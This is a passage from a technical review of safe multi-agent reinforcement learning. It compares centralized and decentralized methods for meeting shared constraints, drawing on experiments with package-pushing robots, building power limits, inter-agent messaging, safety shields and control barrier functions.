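A central learner that sees everything still has to work out which agent should change its behaviour. *SafeDiSTL* tests this in a task where three robots push a package to a goal without letting it come too close to an obstacle. If the package gets too close, one robot may need to push sideways while the other two carry on, but giving all three the same penalty can make them all stop.

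The method assigns blame in four steps:

1. At each step, it measures how far the team is from breaking the constraint. It counts a cost only when a violation is worse than any earlier one in the episode, so the costs add up to the worst violation.
2. It uses a differentiable simulator to calculate how strongly a small change in each robot's action would have affected the safety margin over the whole episode. This includes delayed effects.
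3. It turns these sensitivities into shares that add up to one at each step.
4. It multiplies each new cost by the robot's share and by the number of robots.

Suppose the package was at worst 1 centimetre too close to an obstacle and is now 4 centimetres too close, so the new cost is 3 centimetres. If the robots' shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their costs are 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9 centimetres, which still average 3. Dividing the cost among the robots does not loosen the limit, because the multiplier λ depends on the original team cost.

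Each robot's share of the blame depends only on the size of its influence, so a robot that pushes the package away from the obstacle can receive as much blame as one that pushes it closer. The method also needs a differentiable simulator, or many extra simulation runs to estimate the derivatives.

The researchers trained every method centrally with six random starts. Safe success in the table means the package reached the goal without violating the constraint at any point in the episode.

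| Obstacles | Method | Reached goal | Kept constraint | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MAPPO, reward only | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| 1 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| 1 | SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |
| 2 | SafeDiSTL | 23.8% | 55.4% | 16.2% |
| 3 | MAPPO, reward only | 17.9% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 3 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 17.1% | 21.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | SafeDiSTL | 13.1% | 17.4% | 3.5% |

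MACPO never reached the goal. With one obstacle, MAPPO-Lagrangian had a lower safe success rate than MAPPO, which ignores the constraint. Access to everyone's information during training was not enough to ensure that the agents met the shared constraint. Assigning blame helped a great deal with one obstacle, but safe success fell from 35.6% with one obstacle to 3.5% with three. With three, the lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian was within the variation between runs.

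Part of that drop comes from the task itself, since even MAPPO reached the goal much less often with three obstacles. But SafeDiSTL also satisfied the constraint much less often. Limited observation is unlikely to explain this, because each robot observes the package, all the obstacles, and the positions and velocities of both other robots. The researchers did not test a joint controller, so how much of the loss a coordinator at run time could recover is unknown.

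MAPPO-Lagrangian trained a separate network for each robot here, while SafeDiSTL's robots shared one. So a better test of blame assignment is a version of SafeDiSTL that shares a network but divides the blame equally. With one obstacle, the best such version achieved 5.6% safe success. With three obstacles, it reached the goal in only 1.7% of episodes. It satisfied the constraint in 70.8%, four times as often as SafeDiSTL, but mostly because it did not deliver the package.

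Blame assignment did not help in every task. In a traffic task, six agents control how many vehicles enter a shared city centre with limited capacity. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO and exceeded the limit for only 0.3% as long. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian completed 48% and 43% as many trips as MAPPO. But a version of SafeDiSTL that blamed all agents equally completed 79%, and it exceeded the limit for almost as little time as the original. Equal shares may be close to right in this task because the number of vehicles in the centre is the sum of every district's contribution. Responsibility is much less equal in the package task, where clearance depends on the robots' combined pushes.

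In the third task, four agents travel through narrow openings and must stay close enough to communicate. SafeDiSTL achieved 43.9% safe success and MAPPO-Lagrangian 32.8%, though the two methods satisfied the constraint about equally often.

Changing how the penalty for violations adapts had a larger effect than any of this. Replacing fixed steps with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts its own step sizes, took the equal-blame version in the traffic task from almost never exceeding the limit to exceeding it as much as MAPPO. In the third task, a version with a per-step cost went from satisfying the constraint in 90% of episodes to satisfying it in 12%. Differences this large could easily hide the effect of removing a coordinator or be mistaken for it.

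### Team size

Researchers often justify decentralized training by the cost of centralized training in large teams, but these experiments provide little direct evidence for it. The largest team for each method was:

- 25 agents for Ying's method and for MAPPO-Lagrangian, with or without global information
- 10 agents for CG-CMARL, independent Q-learning and QMIX
- 6 agents for SafeDiSTL and MACPO
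- 5 agents for DePAint and CMIX

These are the sizes researchers chose to test, and the methods may work with more.

The exponential growth in joint actions is mainly a problem for a joint controller. Ten agents with 25 actions each have almost 10¹⁴ joint actions, while Max-Sum needs about 280,000 operations to choose one. A central critic that only scores the team's situation does not have to list joint actions, and its input grows roughly in proportion to the team's size. Hassan and colleagues argue that this still makes training slow and uses a lot of memory. With 25 agents, however, MAPPO-Lagrangian using global information still came close to the best result.

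QMIX had the clearest problems. In the Spread experiments, it covered up to 7.8% of the landmarks with three agents and at most 0.9% with ten, while independent Q-learning stayed above 12% throughout. But QMIX was already the weakest method with three agents, so team size alone doesn't explain its poor results.

Decentralized training can also scale poorly. In DePAint, each agent stores the whole team's policy, so total storage grows with the square of the team's size. Scal-MAPPO-L, a 2024 method, truncates the advantage estimates to try to make constrained training scale. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* classes it as only partly decentralized, and none of these studies tests it.

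The table below collects the comparisons. Reward and violation describe the decentralized version relative to the centralized one.

| Study and task | Agents | Random starts | Centralized and decentralized versions | Reward | Violation | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, Pistonball | 10 | 3–6 | MAPPO-Lagrangian with global or neighbourhood information | 5–19% lower | 1.4–3.2 times as large | Values of the limits, spread of violations, feasible runs, tuning of decentralized versions |
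| Ying and colleagues, wireless | 25 | 3–6 | Same | 6–7% lower | 3.0–3.9 times as large | Same |
| Hassan and colleagues, navigation | 3–5 | 5 | CMIX (CTDE) and DePAint (messages, global state visible) | Similar with 3 agents, higher with 4 and 5 | No comparison | CMIX's violations, feasible runs |
| *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Spread | 3–10 | 2 | MAPPO-Lagrangian and independent Q-learning | 1.3–2.1 times the coverage | 3.4–8.4 times the collisions | Independent learners with adjustable prices, feasible runs |
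| *SafeDiSTL*, three tasks | 3–6 | 6 | CTDE only | No comparison | No comparison | Any decentralized training, any joint controller |

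## Experiments that vary communication between agents

When agents share only a total budget, they can perform as well as they would with a central coordinator by exchanging a single number with their neighbours. This evidence comes from one simulated power grid, where the limit was fairly easy to meet once the buildings pooled it. In tasks where one agent's actions affect another's situation, messages often raise reward but help less with meeting the constraint, and sending more of them can make results worse.

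### Seven buildings and one power limit

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested their price-consensus method on a simulated district of seven buildings with solar panels and batteries. The buildings form two weakly linked groups, and one building in each group has twice the demand of the others. Each hour, every building's agent observes the building's demand, its battery charge and the electricity price, then decides how much energy to take from the grid and the battery and whether to postpone demand. The agent's reward is the negative of the building's electricity bill.

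The district's grid consumption must average at most 27% of peak demand, which is 47.14 kWh per hour. Each building must also meet all its own demand in the long run. A second, private price enforces this requirement, and the buildings never exchange it.

The researchers trained one policy for each type of building and ran the same policies for 3,000 hours with and without messages. Grid consumption stayed below the limit in both runs. With messages, the buildings settled on a common price and their unmet demand levelled off. Without messages, the prices of the two large buildings rose to the maximum of 15, unmet demand kept growing, and the district's electricity cost more. The buildings therefore could not both stay below the grid limit and keep unmet demand stable without communicating.

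A rough calculation explains the failure. With messages, the district used 44.89 kWh per hour. If grid use is proportional to demand, each large building needs about 10 kWh and each small one about 5. Without messages, every building aims for 6.7 kWh, an equal share of the limit. The small buildings leave capacity unused, and the large ones can never meet their needs. The same calculation fits the results at the other limits.

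| Limit, share of peak demand | Total allowed (kWh) | Equal share (kWh) | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34.9 | 5.0 | Fails | Not reported |
| 27% | 47.1 | 6.7 | Works | Fails |
| 30% | 52.4 | 7.5 | Works | Fails |
| 40% | 69.8 | 10.0 | Works | Fails |
| 50% | 87.3 | 12.5 | Works | Not reported |

At 20%, the district needs more than its whole allowance, so a coordinator could not have helped either. At 40%, an equal share is almost exactly what a large building needs, which leaves no margin.

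The calculation also suggests that quotas of 10.5 kWh for large buildings and 5.2 kWh for small ones would cover both types within the 27% limit without any messages, though the study does not test unequal quotas. The designer would need to know each building's demand in advance to set them, so messages should be most useful when demand shifts unpredictably between buildings.

### The same buildings with a central coordinator

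Amaya-Corredor and colleagues then replaced the seven local prices with a single price, which a central component updated from the true total. They ran both versions with the same policies and the same ten random seeds, so only the coordination differed.

| | Messages between neighbours | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Grid consumption (limit 47.14 kWh) | 44.887 kWh | 44.888 kWh |
| Runs within the limit | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
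| Energy cost | $872,978 | $872,229 |
| Price of grid use (λ) | 1.49 | 2.11 |

Energy cost almost the same without the coordinator (0.086% ± 0.075% more). This is the most direct measurement of how much decentralization adds to cost at run time when agents share a budget.

However, consumption stayed about 5% below the limit. Over 3,000 hours, that much slack would have lowered the central price by almost 10, far more than the 2.11 it settled at. The price must therefore have hit its floor of zero repeatedly, and at those times the limit put no pressure on the buildings.

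The agents also had little control over their average consumption. A building that must eventually meet all its demand has to take from the grid whatever its solar panels and battery do not supply, so any method that meets the demand requirement will draw a similar total. This probably explains why prices of 1.49 and 2.11 led to the same consumption, although the consensus bound allowed a large difference. The researchers had measured the buildings' sensitivity to λ with the private price fixed, but in the actual runs the private price could adjust and cancel out the difference.

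They also ran the method with 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 agents. Computing time grew in proportion to the number of agents, and the agents agreed on a price at every size. Training took 27 minutes in total, because two policies served all the buildings. But the scaling results cover only computing time and agreement on the price, not consumption, cost or unmet demand with 1,000 agents, and agents can agree on a price that is too low.

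For a further comparison, the researchers used four standard multi-agent algorithms, including MAPPO, with fixed penalty weights. They had trained agents with 414 pairs of weights to find suitable ones, and only seven pairs met both requirements. Even with one of those seven, two of the four algorithms clearly exceeded the grid limit. This is stronger evidence against fixed penalties than against central training, since only the consensus method could adjust its prices as it ran.

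A harder test would need a limit that forces buildings to give something up, such as demand they can drop for a penalty. Demand should also move between buildings in ways no designer could anticipate, and one building's consumption should affect another's supply, for example through the voltage on a shared line. This coupling would break the assumption of separable dynamics on which the method depends. The test should also vary the amount of communication. The published runs compare one exchange per hour with none, so they do not show how quickly the gap closes as communication increases between those two levels.

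### Warnings before danger

*Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) proposes a method in which agents communicate only when they expect trouble. Each agent has a hazard predictor that estimates the agent's probability of incurring a significant cost within the next eight steps. If the probability passes a threshold, the agent posts a message to a shared blackboard. The message contains a summary of the agent's state, a learned description of its intention, a signal for whether it will yield, and the predicted risk. Each agent reads up to three messages from other agents, choosing those whose senders are in states most similar to its own. The threshold adjusts automatically so that agents post in about 5% of steps.

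Training uses central critics, so the experiment measures what run-time messages add to centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE). The blackboard is also a single shared component, although it only stores messages and gives no instructions.

In the main tasks, agents control different joints of one simulated robot, which incurs a cost whenever it moves too fast. The cost budget is 25 per episode. The table shows feasible return, the best reward at any checkpoint whose average cost was within the budget. HalfCheetah is a two-legged robot controlled by two agents, and Ant is a four-legged robot controlled by four.

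| Version | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2054 | 1468 |
| No blackboard | 1907 | 1365 |
| Every agent posts at every step | 1915 | 1284 |
| Hazard predictor left untrained | 1936 | 566 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1904 | 1374 |

The blackboard raised the return by about 8% on both robots. Average cost stayed within the budget with or without it, so the messages improved reward rather than compliance. Without the blackboard, Co2PO scored almost the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian, which suggests that its lead comes from the messages. This is a little surprising, because Co2PO's learning rate is also more than five times as high and its initial penalty on violations is about an eighth as large.

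Constant posting removed nearly all the gain on HalfCheetah, and on Ant it was worse than having no blackboard. Patel and Truong suggest that unnecessary messages add noise to what the agents read. Leaving the hazard predictor untrained, so that messages were badly timed, did far more damage on Ant, where it was much worse than sending no messages. It cut the return by more than half and raised the cost from 11.3 to 28.2, above the budget.

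Co2PO's safety results are weaker than its returns. On the four robot tasks, it exceeded the budget in 29% to 45% of evaluation episodes, while MAPPO-Lagrangian never did. These rates seem to include evaluations from early in training, when Co2PO tolerates violations to learn faster. It took 1.6 to 2.8 million of its 3 million training steps to become compliant. MAPPO-Lagrangian used only 1 to 2 units of a budget of 25, so a less cautious version might have achieved higher returns.

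Patel and Truong also tested three navigation tasks. In two of them, every method exceeded the budget in every episode, with or without messages. In the third, no method incurred any cost, so it did not test constraint satisfaction. All results come from three random seeds.

### Switching the messages off

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, tested run-time messages more directly, using the same kind of robots. Their agents learn mostly inside a world model, a simulator learned from experience. At each step, an agent receives its teammates' previous actions and summaries of what they have observed. In a second version, the agents learn with these messages but act without them. The cost limit is again 25.

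| Robot | Reward with messages | Reward without | Cost with messages | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 agents | 1836 ± 678 | 1491 ± 80 | 17.4 ± 15.1 | 19.4 ± 30.3 |
| Ant, 4 agents | 1574 ± 304 | 1657 ± 162 | 0.5 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.9 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | 2527 ± 229 | 982 ± 1303 | 16.6 ± 2.0 | 64.4 ± 103.8 |

On Ant, the messages made no clear difference. On HalfCheetah, removing them cut the average reward by 61% and almost quadrupled the average cost, to 64.4. But each average covers three runs, and the large spread in cost is possible only if one run had a cost of about 184 and the other two stayed below 10. Two of the three runs therefore met the limit without messages and the third failed badly, which is a different risk for a deployed system than a moderate overrun every time.

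These agents had also learned to use information that they then lost. A team that learned without messages from the start might do better, so the result may overstate the value of communication. The result is most relevant to a system whose network fails after deployment.

### Limited bandwidth

A related question is how much communication a team needs. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026) finds that few studies test limited bandwidth and that research does not yet fully account for noisy and lost messages. The bandwidth experiments below measure task performance without a safety constraint.

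In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026), agents succeeded in 13.8% of episodes without communication and in 35.2% with full communication, which took 2,800 bits per episode. Sending messages at random times used half as many bits and gave 39% of the improvement that full communication did. A method that learned which messages mattered used 79% of the bits and gave 83% of the improvement. There is little sign here that extra bits stop helping beyond some point.

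Other experiments do find redundant messages. In *MUTE* (2026), agents in a StarCraft scenario performed much worse when they had to learn with a lower communication rate. The paper therefore proposes training a team with full communication first, then removing the messages that do not affect the team's reward. *Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis Perspective* (2025) reports that blanking out parts of the messages agents received sometimes improved their performance.

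These findings fit the Co2PO results, where selective posting helped and constant posting did not, and the earlier Pistonball experiments, where a communication radius of 3 worked no better than a radius of 1 for 20 agents. The amount of communication is therefore a poor guide to its value. Random cuts remove useful messages along with redundant ones, while more messages give each agent more to sort through as it learns.

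Comparing methods fairly requires a common measure of bandwidth. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026) proposes one that combines the length of a message, the number of communication rounds per step and the share of the team that receives it. By such a measure, the buildings' single price would use very little bandwidth, and a blackboard message with several learned vectors would use much more. The constrained experiments described here do not compare methods at equal bandwidth.

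### Late and lost messages

If a channel drops each message independently with probability p, a run of consecutive losses lasts 1/(1 − p) steps on average, as *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) points out. This is two steps at a loss rate of 50% and ten at 90%. Real interference often affects many messages in a row, so actual runs of losses can last longer.

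The best evidence on how delay affects a safety constraint comes from drones and cars, most of which follow designed rules rather than learned policies. *Robust MADER* (2023) describes a planner for drones that share airspace without a coordinator. After choosing a new path, a drone checks for conflicting messages for a fixed time before it commits. In the meantime, the other drones have to avoid both its old path and its new one. The researchers added delays of up to 300 milliseconds to every message. When the checking time was at least as long as the longest delay, every simulated flight was collision-free, while competing planners had failures. This safety required more cautious paths and longer travel times.

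The hardware tests for the first version, *Robust MADER* (2022), included flights with the older planner, which lacks the check. In those flights, a separate safety mechanism detected seven potential collisions caused by delays, the kind the check prevents.

In *An Efficient Safety-oriented Car-following Model for Connected Automated Vehicles Considering Discrete Signals* (2023), losing up to 10% of messages had little effect on a line of simulated cars. At 50%, the cars still did not collide, but they kept larger gaps, so fewer fit on the road.

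Message loss reduces safety when the design leaves too little margin for it. *Can listening to more neighbours help CAVs be faster and safer?* (2023) simulated traffic with different shares of connected cars. Cars that received data from several vehicles ahead had fewer near-collisions than cars that received data from only one. Dropped messages substantially increased near-collisions at every share except 100%. When all cars were connected, there were no near-collisions even with dropped messages, which the study attributes to well-tuned controllers and following distances.

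Whether a lost message reduces reward or breaks the constraint depends largely on what an agent does when it receives no messages. A drone that waits or a car that drops back loses time, but a building that keeps consuming at an outdated price may push the district over its limit. The smart-grid study did not test lost or late messages, and Dai and colleagues leave truly lossy communication to future work.

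### What the messages contain

Message delays should cause fewer problems when agents share their plans than when they share only their current state. At 20 metres per second, a car's reported position is 10 metres out of date after half a second, but its planned path may still be accurate. *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026) tested this by connecting a real car and real radio equipment to a traffic simulator. When a network attack delayed messages, car-following was more resilient if cars shared their intentions than if they shared only their current status. This finding covers only car-following, and *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2026) notes a lack of large-scale quantitative studies of intention sharing.

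Intentions can also conflict, so agents need a rule for resolving the conflicts. *SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied automated cars that share a junction without traffic lights with human drivers. Each automated car decides whether to stop or go, sends that decision to the others, and then applies a local rule that can change "go" to "stop" if the plans clash. In the main simulation, the collision rate was 0.10% and 97.53% of vehicles completed their crossing. Performance was worse when the cars did not exchange intentions. The policy remained robust over the message delays and loss rates tested, but this robustness does not come from the messages alone, because the local rule can also stop a car.

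Sharing observations can work better than giving each agent global information. In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, Du, Gou and Cai (2025) trained agents to reach separate goals without colliding. Their agents exchanged observations within a short radius, while the comparison method, a version of MACPO with memory, had global information. With six agents, the communicating team succeeded in 93% of episodes and averaged 4.1 collisions, while the MACPO team never succeeded and averaged 23.5. But the communicating agents also used a graph neural network, which suits this kind of data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of communication. An earlier method with the same radius and a similar type of network, but a fixed collision penalty, succeeded in only 52% of episodes and averaged 11.7 collisions. How a team learns from its constraint can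 therefore matter as much as the information it receives.

Agents can also exchange the parameters of their policies. Dai and colleagues tested this on the 25-user wireless task, where each user's behaviour depended 90% on its own parameters and 10% on its neighbours'. Over 16 random seeds, their method earned more reward than both Ying's method and MAPPO-Lagrangian, and it was the first of the three to meet the limits. They did not test a version without the 10% share, so it is uncertain whether exchanging parameters caused the advantage.

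| Content of messages | Comparison | Reward with messages | Constraint with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Amaya-Corredor and colleagues: same policies with and without messages | Lower energy cost, amount not stated | Grid limit and demand both met, instead of the grid limit only |
| States and intentions, when risk is high | Patel and Truong: with and without the blackboard | About 8% higher | Average cost within budget either way |
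| Past actions and summaries of observations | Shmueli and Shperberg: acting with and without messages | 2.6 times as high on HalfCheetah, no clear change on Ant | One run in three fails without messages on HalfCheetah, no clear change on Ant |
| Observations of nearby agents | Du and colleagues: against MACPO with global information | Higher for every team size | 17–27% as many collisions |
| Policy parameters and prices | Dai and colleagues: against two other algorithms | Highest of the three | Limits met first |

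Only the first three rows isolate the effect of the messages, and they come from different tasks, so we cannot rank the types of content by the sizes of the gains. The results do agree with the theory, since a price was enough for the buildings' shared total, while the drones needed each other's planned paths. To separate the value of the content from the difficulty of the task, an experiment would have to send prices, observations and intentions in turn over the same channel, at equal bandwidth and under the same constraint.

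## Experiments on limits that must hold at every step

Prices and messages can correct an overrun after it happens, which is enough for a constraint on an average. Nothing can undo a collision, so designers usually enforce per-step constraints by checking each action before it takes effect. A central component can check every action, or each agent can check its own.

### Splitting a shield

A shield prevents unsafe actions either by limiting an agent to safe choices or by replacing any unsafe action the agent proposes with a safe one. It also blocks actions that would make a later violation unavoidable, such as driving towards a cliff too fast to stop. To build a shield, a program treats the task as a game in which the environment can make any move the model allows and the agents must always have a reply that obeys the rule.

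A central shield for a team checks joint actions, so it must know what every agent is about to do. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) convert such a shield into individual shields, one per agent, that need no communication. Every combination of actions that the individual shields permit must be safe, and each agent must be able to update its shield from its own observations.

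Suppose robots A and B stand in a row with one empty cell between them, A on the left, and each can move left, stay or move right. The only unsafe joint action is for A to move right while B moves left. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It picks any safe joint action, such as both robots staying, and permits each robot its part.
2. It considers "left" for A, which is safe if B stays, and permits it.
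3. It considers "right" for A. B so far has permission only to stay, so this is safe too.
4. It considers "left" for B and rejects it, because A might move right.
5. It considers "right" for B, which is safe whatever A does, and permits it.

| | B moves left | B stays | B moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moves left | Safe but blocked | Permitted | Permitted |
| A stays | Safe but blocked | Permitted | Permitted |
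| A moves right | Collision | Permitted | Permitted |

The split shields permit six of the eight safe joint actions. A has the right of way because the algorithm processed A first. The loss is larger when the robots are next to each other. A central shield then lets both move in the same direction, but split shields that start from "both stay" only let each robot stay or back away, so the two cannot travel in convoy.

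This is the same problem as with the product policy, but with permissions instead of probabilities. The robots have one advantage over the pair in the corridor that tossed separate coins, which is that both see their relative position, so the right of way can change with it.

Melcer and colleagues tested the method on four grid maps where two agents have to swap places, and on a task with momentum. On the grids, each agent has five actions, which makes 25 joint actions. The central shield permits 23.30 of these on average, and the split shields permit 22.07. Splitting the shield therefore raises the average number of blocked joint actions from 1.70 to 2.93, and the extra restrictions apply when the agents are close together.

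The table gives the average return from random starting positions. In the momentum task, the agents must also stay within ten cells of each other.

| Task | Central shield | Split shields | No shield | Violations per 100 episodes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR map | 78.6 | 76.1 | 83.6 | 2.0 |
| MIT map | 82.6 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon map | 88.4 | 80.3 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
| SUNY map | 78.1 | 73.1 | 77.3 | 0.4 |
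| Momentum, speeds visible | 94.6 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 2.8 |
| Momentum, speeds hidden | 70.8 | 80.5 | 33.2 | 115.7 |

Agents with either kind of shield never broke the rule. All the agents on the grids were independent Q-learners, so the comparison isolates the effect of decentralizing enforcement. Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shield is consistently better. But agents with split shields scored 8 points lower on Pentagon and 5 points lower on SUNY, differences of more than twice the combined standard error, so the restriction probably lowered scores there. With hidden speeds, agents with split shields scored about 10 points higher. Melcer and colleagues do not explain why, but having fewer actions to choose from may have made learning easier.

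The split removes the coordinator only at run time, because someone still has to build the central shield first. That shield's size tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents, and the grid shield already had 71,130 states for two agents before simplification. The shield's reliability also depends on the accuracy of its model, and Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their model that contained subtle but serious bugs.

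*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), by Ingy ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, reports that building a central shield failed for more than two agents on similar maps. The researchers instead gave each part of the state space its own shield. These shields prevented every collision, while an unshielded learner had about 14,400 in one example. But they do not share information, and *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that they reject valid moves at the borders between parts, so agents get stuck there and need extra steps.

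Another approach addresses the arbitrary choice of who gets the right of way. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches for several sets of local obligations, each of which guarantees that the team follows its rule. The agents then learn which set allows the most reward.

### Training for zero violations

A shield needs a model of what is safe. In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) instead try to build safety into the learned policy. Their method, Def-MARL, follows the CTDE scheme and aims for zero violations by any agent at any step.

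Lagrange multipliers work badly with limits that must hold at every step. If the limit is zero and the cost cannot be negative, the multiplier can rise but never fall, and a very high multiplier makes training unstable.

Def-MARL replaces the price with a budget z for the cost of the task, such as the time it takes. Let J(π) be that cost, and let h(π) be the worst violation by any agent at any step, with negative values meaning that there was room to spare. The epigraph form of the problem is

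minimize z subject to min over π of max(h(π), J(π) − z) ≤ 0.

For a given budget z, training reduces either the worst violation or the amount by which the cost exceeds z, whichever is larger. Suppose the fastest safe way through a corridor takes 12 seconds. No policy can bring both terms to zero with a budget of 10, but one can with a budget of 12, so 12 is the smallest budget that works and therefore the solution. Because z is subtracted from the cost, a large z does not inflate the training updates as a large multiplier on the violations does.

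A central learner trains one policy over many budgets, and the policy takes the budget z as an input. Each agent also learns to predict its own worst future violation, Vᵢ, from its observation oᵢ. When the agents act, they must find the smallest budget that is safe for the whole team, which seems to require a central estimate of the team's cost.

The main theorem shows that it does not. The team's worst violation is the maximum of the agents' worst violations, so the team is safe exactly when every agent is. Each agent can therefore solve

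zᵢ = the smallest z′ for which Vᵢ(oᵢ; π(·, z′)) ≤ 0,

which is a search over a single number, and the team's budget is the largest zᵢ. The proof assumes that no two budgets lead to the same cost.

The agents still need to exchange their values of zᵢ to find the largest, and their policies also use information from neighbours. In the main experiments, each agent used its own zᵢ instead of the largest. This gives up the guarantee of an optimal result, but in tests with three agents, 97% to 99% of agents stayed safe with or without the exchange.

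Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with fixed penalties and with MAPPO-Lagrangian on eight simulated tasks. Using the same settings on every task, Def-MARL was about as safe as the safest baselines and performed the tasks about as well as the least safe ones. In one task, three agents had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals. Agents trained with weak penalties left one teammate behind, while strong penalties led them to give up on the goals. Def-MARL and the baselines are all trained centrally, so these results measure the benefit of the epigraph form, not what is lost through decentralization.

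The guarantee of zero violations requires perfect value estimates, but neural networks only approximate them, so zero violations remained a goal. A safety margin compensates for some of the error. In a task where the agents form a line, 93.4% of agents stayed safe with no margin and 100% did with the largest one. The average cost was about 25% higher with the largest margin, but this difference was smaller than the variation in cost.

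A small error per agent also adds up in a large team. The researchers trained a policy with 8 agents and tested it with up to 512 at the same density. The share of safe agents fell only from 99.8% with 32 agents to 99.5% with 512, but the average number of unsafe agents per run rose from about 0.06 to 2.6. Training stopped at 16 agents because the central learner ran out of memory.

The tests with real drones included a central coordinator as a baseline. The baselines use model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. In the central version, one program plans for all the drones. In the decentralized version, each drone plans for itself and assumes the others will keep their current velocity. In the corridor task, three drones had to cover three goals. In the inspection task, two drones had to keep a moving target in sight without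 getting too close. Each method had 16 runs per task.

| Method | Corridor: success | Inspection: safe runs | Inspection: steps with target out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | 100% | 100% | 86 |
| Central MPC | 0%, or 87.5% with assigned goals | 100% | 206 |
| Decentralized MPC | 62.5% with assigned goals | 44% | 251 |

With assigned goals, central MPC succeeded in 14 corridor runs and decentralized MPC in 10, and they failed in different ways. The central planner sometimes left a drone stuck behind the corridor. Under decentralized planning, drones entered each other's safety zones because their predictions were wrong, and then had no valid plan left. (The zones are larger than the drones, so they did not actually crash.)

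Def-MARL outperformed central MPC because the central planner's optimizer got stuck in poor solutions, while Def-MARL had learned during centralized training to send the drones through one by one. Its lead is therefore not evidence that coordinators do harm. Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine runs with seven drones.

### Sharing the duty to avoid each other

A control barrier function measures how far a system is from danger. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. In its simplest form, the rule for using it is

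dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses. A safety filter applies this rule at every moment by making the smallest change to the planned controls that satisfies it.

Suppose two robots drive towards each other, h is the distance between them beyond the required minimum, and γ is 0.5 per second. When h is 4 metres, they may approach each other at a combined speed of up to 2 metres per second. A central filter checks only the sum, so if one robot plans to drive at 1.8 metres per second and the other at 0.1, it leaves both speeds unchanged. A decentralized filter has to divide the allowance in advance. With an equal split, each robot may drive at no more than 1 metre per second, so the faster one has to slow down even though the pair was safe. The split keeps the robots safe because the two shares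 add up to the whole allowance, but some of it goes unused, as happened with the buildings that had fixed power quotas.

Splitting a constraint equally can also require more from a robot than it can deliver. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, therefore divide the constraint in proportion to each robot's maximum acceleration. Suppose a truck that can brake at 1 metre per second squared meets a robot that can brake at 5, and together they need 4. An equal split requires 2 from the truck, which is twice its limit. A proportional split requires about 0.7 from the truck and 3.3 from the robot, so both stay within their limits. One of the paper's three schemes works even if the robots have to estimate each other's limits from what they observe.

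A crowd can leave a robot with no permitted action. Suppose three robots, A, B and C, are in a row, and both neighbouring pairs have to separate with an acceleration of 4. Equal shares require B to accelerate at 2 away from A and at 2 away from C, which are opposite directions. A central filter could assign B no acceleration and have A and C each accelerate away from it at 4, if they can. Garg and colleagues add that acceleration limits are hard to build into a hand-made barrier function, so even a central filter may find no solution.

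Several recent methods choose the shares more carefully:

- *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) calculates the best split by optimization. Any valid split keeps the team safe if all robots can meet their shares, and each robot can check this from its own constraints.
- *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) shifts the work away from robots that cannot easily move in the required direction.
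- *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) makes the approaching vehicle responsible, like the rear car in a queue.
- *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) has neighbours divide the duties by auction, so that each robot enforces fewer constraints.

Even a filter that always finds a permitted action can stop the team permanently. If two robots meet exactly head-on and each has its goal behind the other, both slow down as h shrinks and eventually stop. Each filter would also permit its robot to reverse, but stopping changes the robot's intended motion less. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) shows that such deadlocks lie on the boundary of the safe set, where the pull towards the goals exactly balances the push of the safety constraints.

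The two robots stop partly because their filters don't plan ahead. A central filter that only minimizes the change at the current moment would stop them too. To get past each other, the robots need a plan or a rule that breaks the symmetry. The 2022 paper provides a decentralized rule that provably brings the robots safely to their goals. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds an indicator that detects when the robots need to resolve a deadlock.

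### Finding paths for many agents

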